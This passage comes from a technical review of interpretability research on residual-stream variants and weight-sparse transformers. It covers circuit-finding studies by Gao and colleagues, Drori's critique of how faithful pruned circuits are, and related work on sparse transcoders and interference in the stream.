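Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. Some need only a small change. Researchers can still calculate the virtual weights between two layers, but the model now multiplies them by a number that changes from token to token. This number depends on the read, write and mixing weights in hyper-connections, and is the attention weight in attention residuals. Researchers can record it for a given input, as they already do with the scale factor in normalization, but they no longer have a fixed table of connection strengths that holds for every text.

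Direct logit attribution, which measures how an output directly affects the prediction, works surprisingly well with mHC. Mixing doesn't change the sum of the streams, so if the model adds them up at the end, each output enters the final vector multiplied by the sum of its write weights. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, it counts twice, however much later layers mix the streams. (In practice this is approximate, because the mixing matrices are only nearly doubly stochastic.)

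Methods that examine or edit the residual stream at one point are harder to apply to a model with four streams, because a researcher who wants to extract features or add a steering vector has to choose which stream to use. Crosscoders avoid this choice by covering all four, but they have to reconstruct four times as many numbers. Studying only the dominant stream might be enough in a collapsed model, but not in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the dominant stream changes with depth.

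Attention residuals in their full form keep no running total. In an ordinary transformer, a vector that a researcher adds to the stream remains there for every later layer. With full attention residuals, a vector added to one layer's input affects later layers only by changing that layer's output. To affect later layers directly, the researcher has to edit one of the stored outputs, which may also change how much attention each layer gives to the other outputs. However, the attention weights show which earlier outputs a layer draws on, which the sum in an ordinary stream does not. With groups of eight, the weights show only which group the layer draws on.

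## Sparse weights: keeping the shared stream but limiting who uses it

Hyper-connections and attention residuals change where a model stores its layers' outputs. Weight-sparse transformers keep a single stream that every layer adds to, but most of their weights are zero, so each neuron or attention channel reads from and writes to only a few of the stream's dimensions. The outputs still share the stream, but a researcher can see from the weights which ones use the same dimension.

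### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such models on Python code. Most of the models have eight blocks and a width of 2,048, and in the sparsest ones only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix, including the embedding, and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough.

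The researchers also set all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero at the points where layers read from and write to the stream. They did not restrict the stream itself, which can become dense as many sparse writes add up.

Unlike an ordinary transformer's stream, a sparse model's stream has natural axes, because rotating it would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Writing and reading a concept spread over many dimensions also takes many nonzero weights, so sparsity encourages the model to put each concept in one or a few dimensions.

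### A circuit for closing quotation marks

To find out how a model performs a task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the model that can still perform it. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible and switch off the rest, while still reaching a loss of 0.15, at which the correct answer typically gets a probability of 86%. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single stream dimension that a layer reads or writes. Switching off a node fixes it at its average value over the training text (mean ablation). The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them, called edges, form the circuit.

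One of the simplest circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds positively to both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another responds positively to double quotes and negatively to single ones. They write to two different stream dimensions.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, it attends to the opening quotation mark and copies the sign, which determines the answer.

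The stream carries these two numbers through nine blocks in between. The circuit's two neurons and its attention channels have 41 edges in total, so a researcher who started from them without knowing the task would have only those edges to check.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens and writes the result to stream dimension 1249. A later head detects a nested list when this value is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, so this explanation predicts that the model will fail to recognize long nested lists. The complete model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability.

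Attention layers 2 and 3 both write to dimension 1249, and their outputs are strongly correlated. Removing layer 3's contribution raised the loss by 0.004 nats, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's raised the loss by only 0.0007. Layer 3 therefore mostly amplified layer 2's write instead of disturbing it.

### Circuit size, cost and scale

At the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Switching off only a circuit's nodes in the complete model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so those nodes are necessary for the task.

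However, a sparse model's circuits can have fewer edges without having fewer nodes. If ten neurons each read the same ten dimensions, the circuit has 100 edges. If each reads only one of the ten, it has 10 edges but still ten neurons. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found this effect in pruned vision transformers. The circuits for recognizing a class of images had slightly more nodes than in the dense model, even though they contained about a third as many weights after 70% pruning and a ninth as many after 90%. They took up 15.0% of all nodes in the dense model, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the main pruned models. Zhang removed the weights after training and kept far more of them than Gao and colleagues did, so the result doesn't show that sparse training fails to simplify circuits. But it does mean that a sixteenfold reduction in edges could correspond to a much smaller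 reduction in nodes.

At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of the chip units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, those units can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the other units can perform only about 60 trillion. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

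Larger models offer a better compromise between prediction and circuit size. When Gao and colleagues widened the model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits became smaller. They have not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the existing models, some concepts in the more complex tasks are spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

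Since nobody is likely to build a leading model this way, the researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with linear "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on line endings had a weaker effect. The dense model seems to have a corresponding direction in its stream, but these tests don't show how much other features interfere with it.

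### Whether the circuits describe the model

A small circuit that gives the right answers may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-block models trained on simple stories. Counting nodes instead of edges, Drori found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a period and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and by a lesser margin. Sparse training therefore seems to do more than reduce the number of edges, but Drori also found that the pruning method can produce misleading circuits.

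One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue sentences like "when leo ran to the beach," with "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, instead of "he" and "she". The model had no reason to have learned this task, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version was easier and needed only about 10 nodes.

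Some pruned circuits also worked differently from the complete model. In the complete model, one attention head used to choose a pronoun attended mainly to the name. After pruning, it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels responded to names and almost nothing else. One node that responded positively to male names in the complete model responded negatively to female names after pruning.

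The clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Drori then tested sentences in which both people had the same gender, where only the first rule works. The complete model gave the right answer 81% of the time. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 circuits that performed well on the original sentences. Many of these circuits were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences, so they had used a rule that can't explain the model's behavior.

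Normalization can also let pruned circuits perform well without reflecting how the complete model works. With most nodes switched off, the final stream vector is shorter, and normalization enlarges what remains. A few small contributions can then determine the answer, even though other writes would outweigh them in the complete model. When Drori fixed the normalization factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the factors made the circuits generalize better in a model of width 3,072 but worse in one of width 1,024, so it didn't solve the problem. Zhang also limited this enlargement, because otherwise the pruned vision models' circuits looked smaller than they were.

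These results don't refute every circuit that Gao and colleagues found. Drori set nodes to zero to switch them off, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation but may have made them less faithful. One commenter on Drori's post, apparently from the original team, called the evidence that nodes change their roles "very crisp", but was surprised by the smaller circuits because the team had generally found the opposite. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that mean ablation is an incomplete test. Their explanation of bracket counting has stronger support because it correctly predicted mistakes in the full model.

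Another commenter proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary picks the combination of nodes outside the circuit that does the most damage when switched off, rather than switching them all off. A circuit that depends on discarded nodes canceling each other out would then fail. The interpretability company Goodfire uses adversarial ablation in a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts. Drori does not consider the criticism an argument against sparse training itself, and suggests improving the pruning method and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

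### Testing single weights without pruning

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when a single weight matters, rather than studying circuits. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python function to describe these places. One weight, for example, mattered at the words "import" and "from".

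To check such a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the function applied. The description passed if this undid at least 75% of the weight's total effect on the loss, restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the function applied to at most half of all positions. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new text samples was reliably high enough.

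| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The difference between them is evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand, and the pruning problems can't explain that difference. But the test also favors sparse models. A dense model spreads its work over many more weights, so each one has a smaller effect that is harder to measure and describe, even if a group of them does something simple. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed the test, though the functions could express only simple patterns in nearby tokens.

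### Sparse connections between transcoder features

Drori's *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025) makes the connections sparse in a description of an existing model, rather than training a sparse model from scratch. The features of a cross-layer transcoder, unlike those of an ordinary transcoder, can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. Drori combined these transcoders with sparse autoencoders for the attention layers.

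Drori multiplied each virtual weight V_ij, which connects an earlier feature j to a later feature i, by a mask entry M_ij of 0 or 1. The activation of the later feature became

f_i = σ(Σ_j M_ij V_ij f_j),

where σ is the activation function, f_j are the earlier features' activations, and the sum runs over all earlier layers. For example, if the virtual weights from three active features are 0.8, 0.1 and −0.1, a mask of 1, 0, 0 leaves only the first connection. The mask is the same for every text. Training learned it together with the features, with a penalty for each connection it kept. By contrast, Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights after training, when the features could no longer adapt.

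The training also compared the masked version with an unmasked one that reads the original model's activations at every layer. Without this comparison, the masked version might have learned to produce the right outputs in a completely different way.

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70m, a model with six blocks. Allowing more connections made the reconstruction more accurate. But even with all connections allowed, it was less accurate than the reconstructions from standard transcoders and autoencoders, because each layer received the errors of the layers before it. Many features also never became active, which happened with standard training too. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per active feature, many features and connections made sense, such as a feature for capitalized words after "of", but others did not. Drori doubted that the method revealed much more than the largest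 virtual weights of standard features would, and expected a clear benefit only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

Getting there is hard for two reasons. Two layers with 10,000 features each have 100 million possible connections between them, so masks for a large model would take up an enormous amount of memory. The features may also be too specific. If a later feature responds to animals, but the earlier layer has separate features for elephants, lizards, cats and hundreds of other animals, the later feature needs hundreds of connections instead of one connection to a single "animal" feature. Turner and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their one-layer model.

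The mask also changes only the description of the model. It can remove an interference weight between two features, but the features still overlap in the original model's stream. A sparse description can be wrong in other ways too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single-step connections, which predicts the right behavior but leaves out the intermediate steps.

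### What zeros do to overlap in the stream

Making weights sparse doesn't necessarily reduce the total overlap between outputs. Suppose each output writes with equal strength to four randomly chosen dimensions out of 2,048. Two outputs share a dimension with a probability of about 4 × 4/2,048, or 0.8%, and if they do, their overlap is typically 1/4. All other pairs have no overlap. Dense random directions almost always overlap, but typically by only 1/√2,048, or 0.022. The average squared overlap is the same in both cases:

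0.0078 × (1/4)² ≈ 1/2,048.

Dense and sparse directions distribute the overlap differently. If 50 outputs are active at strength 1, reading one of them has a typical error of about 0.15 with either kind. With dense directions, nearly every read has some error, while with sparse directions about two thirds of reads have none and the rest have errors of 1/4 or more. Training can then determine which outputs share a dimension, and a researcher can list the few that do.

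The stream is still crowded, though. With the usual number of neurons, a model with eight blocks has 40 outputs per stream dimension. If each output writes to four dimensions, about 160 outputs write to each dimension. That is far fewer than the 81,920 in a dense model, but still far from giving each output a separate space. Gao and colleagues did not measure how much these writes disturb one another.

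### Separating the stream from the neurons

The improvements can't be credited to the stream alone, because the zero weights also simplify the neurons. A neuron that reads only a few dimensions is less likely to pick up unrelated writes, but it also has fewer features to mix and so is less likely to be polysemantic. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe a neuron for numbers in Gao and colleagues' model that has only nine nonzero input weights, several of which respond to numbers with a particular count of digits. The neuron might be easy to understand because its inputs contain little interference, because it has few inputs, or both.

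Gao and colleagues' experiment with wider models comes closest to testing the effect of more room in the stream, since they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed. But doubling the width presumably also doubled the number of neurons. Each stream dimension and each neuron would then have had half as many nonzero weights, so the benefit could have come from the sparser use of the stream or from the sparser neurons.

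In some earlier models, they also tried a small version of a separated stream by appending information about each token's position as extra dimensions that layers could read but not write to. The attention heads' activations became sparser, which they count as an improvement in interpretability. Most of their other models have no position vectors at all, so the benefit may have come from having this information rather than from keeping it separate.

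Another experiment suggests that circuits can shrink for reasons unrelated to the stream's dimensions. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models with up to 7 billion parameters so that each head attends to fewer tokens. They kept only about 0.4% of the attention connections without raising the loss, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. The training restricts which tokens exchange information but not which stream dimensions a layer uses, so a small circuit is weak evidence that a model has little interference in its stream.

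To separate the two effects, researchers could train four versions of a model, combining dense or sparse weights with layers that either add their outputs to the stream or append them. All four would need similar prediction accuracy. If appending made dense models as easy to interpret as sparse ones, the shared stream would be the main problem. If neurons in the dense model with appended outputs were still polysemantic, most of the benefit of sparse weights would probably come from their effect inside the MLP layers.
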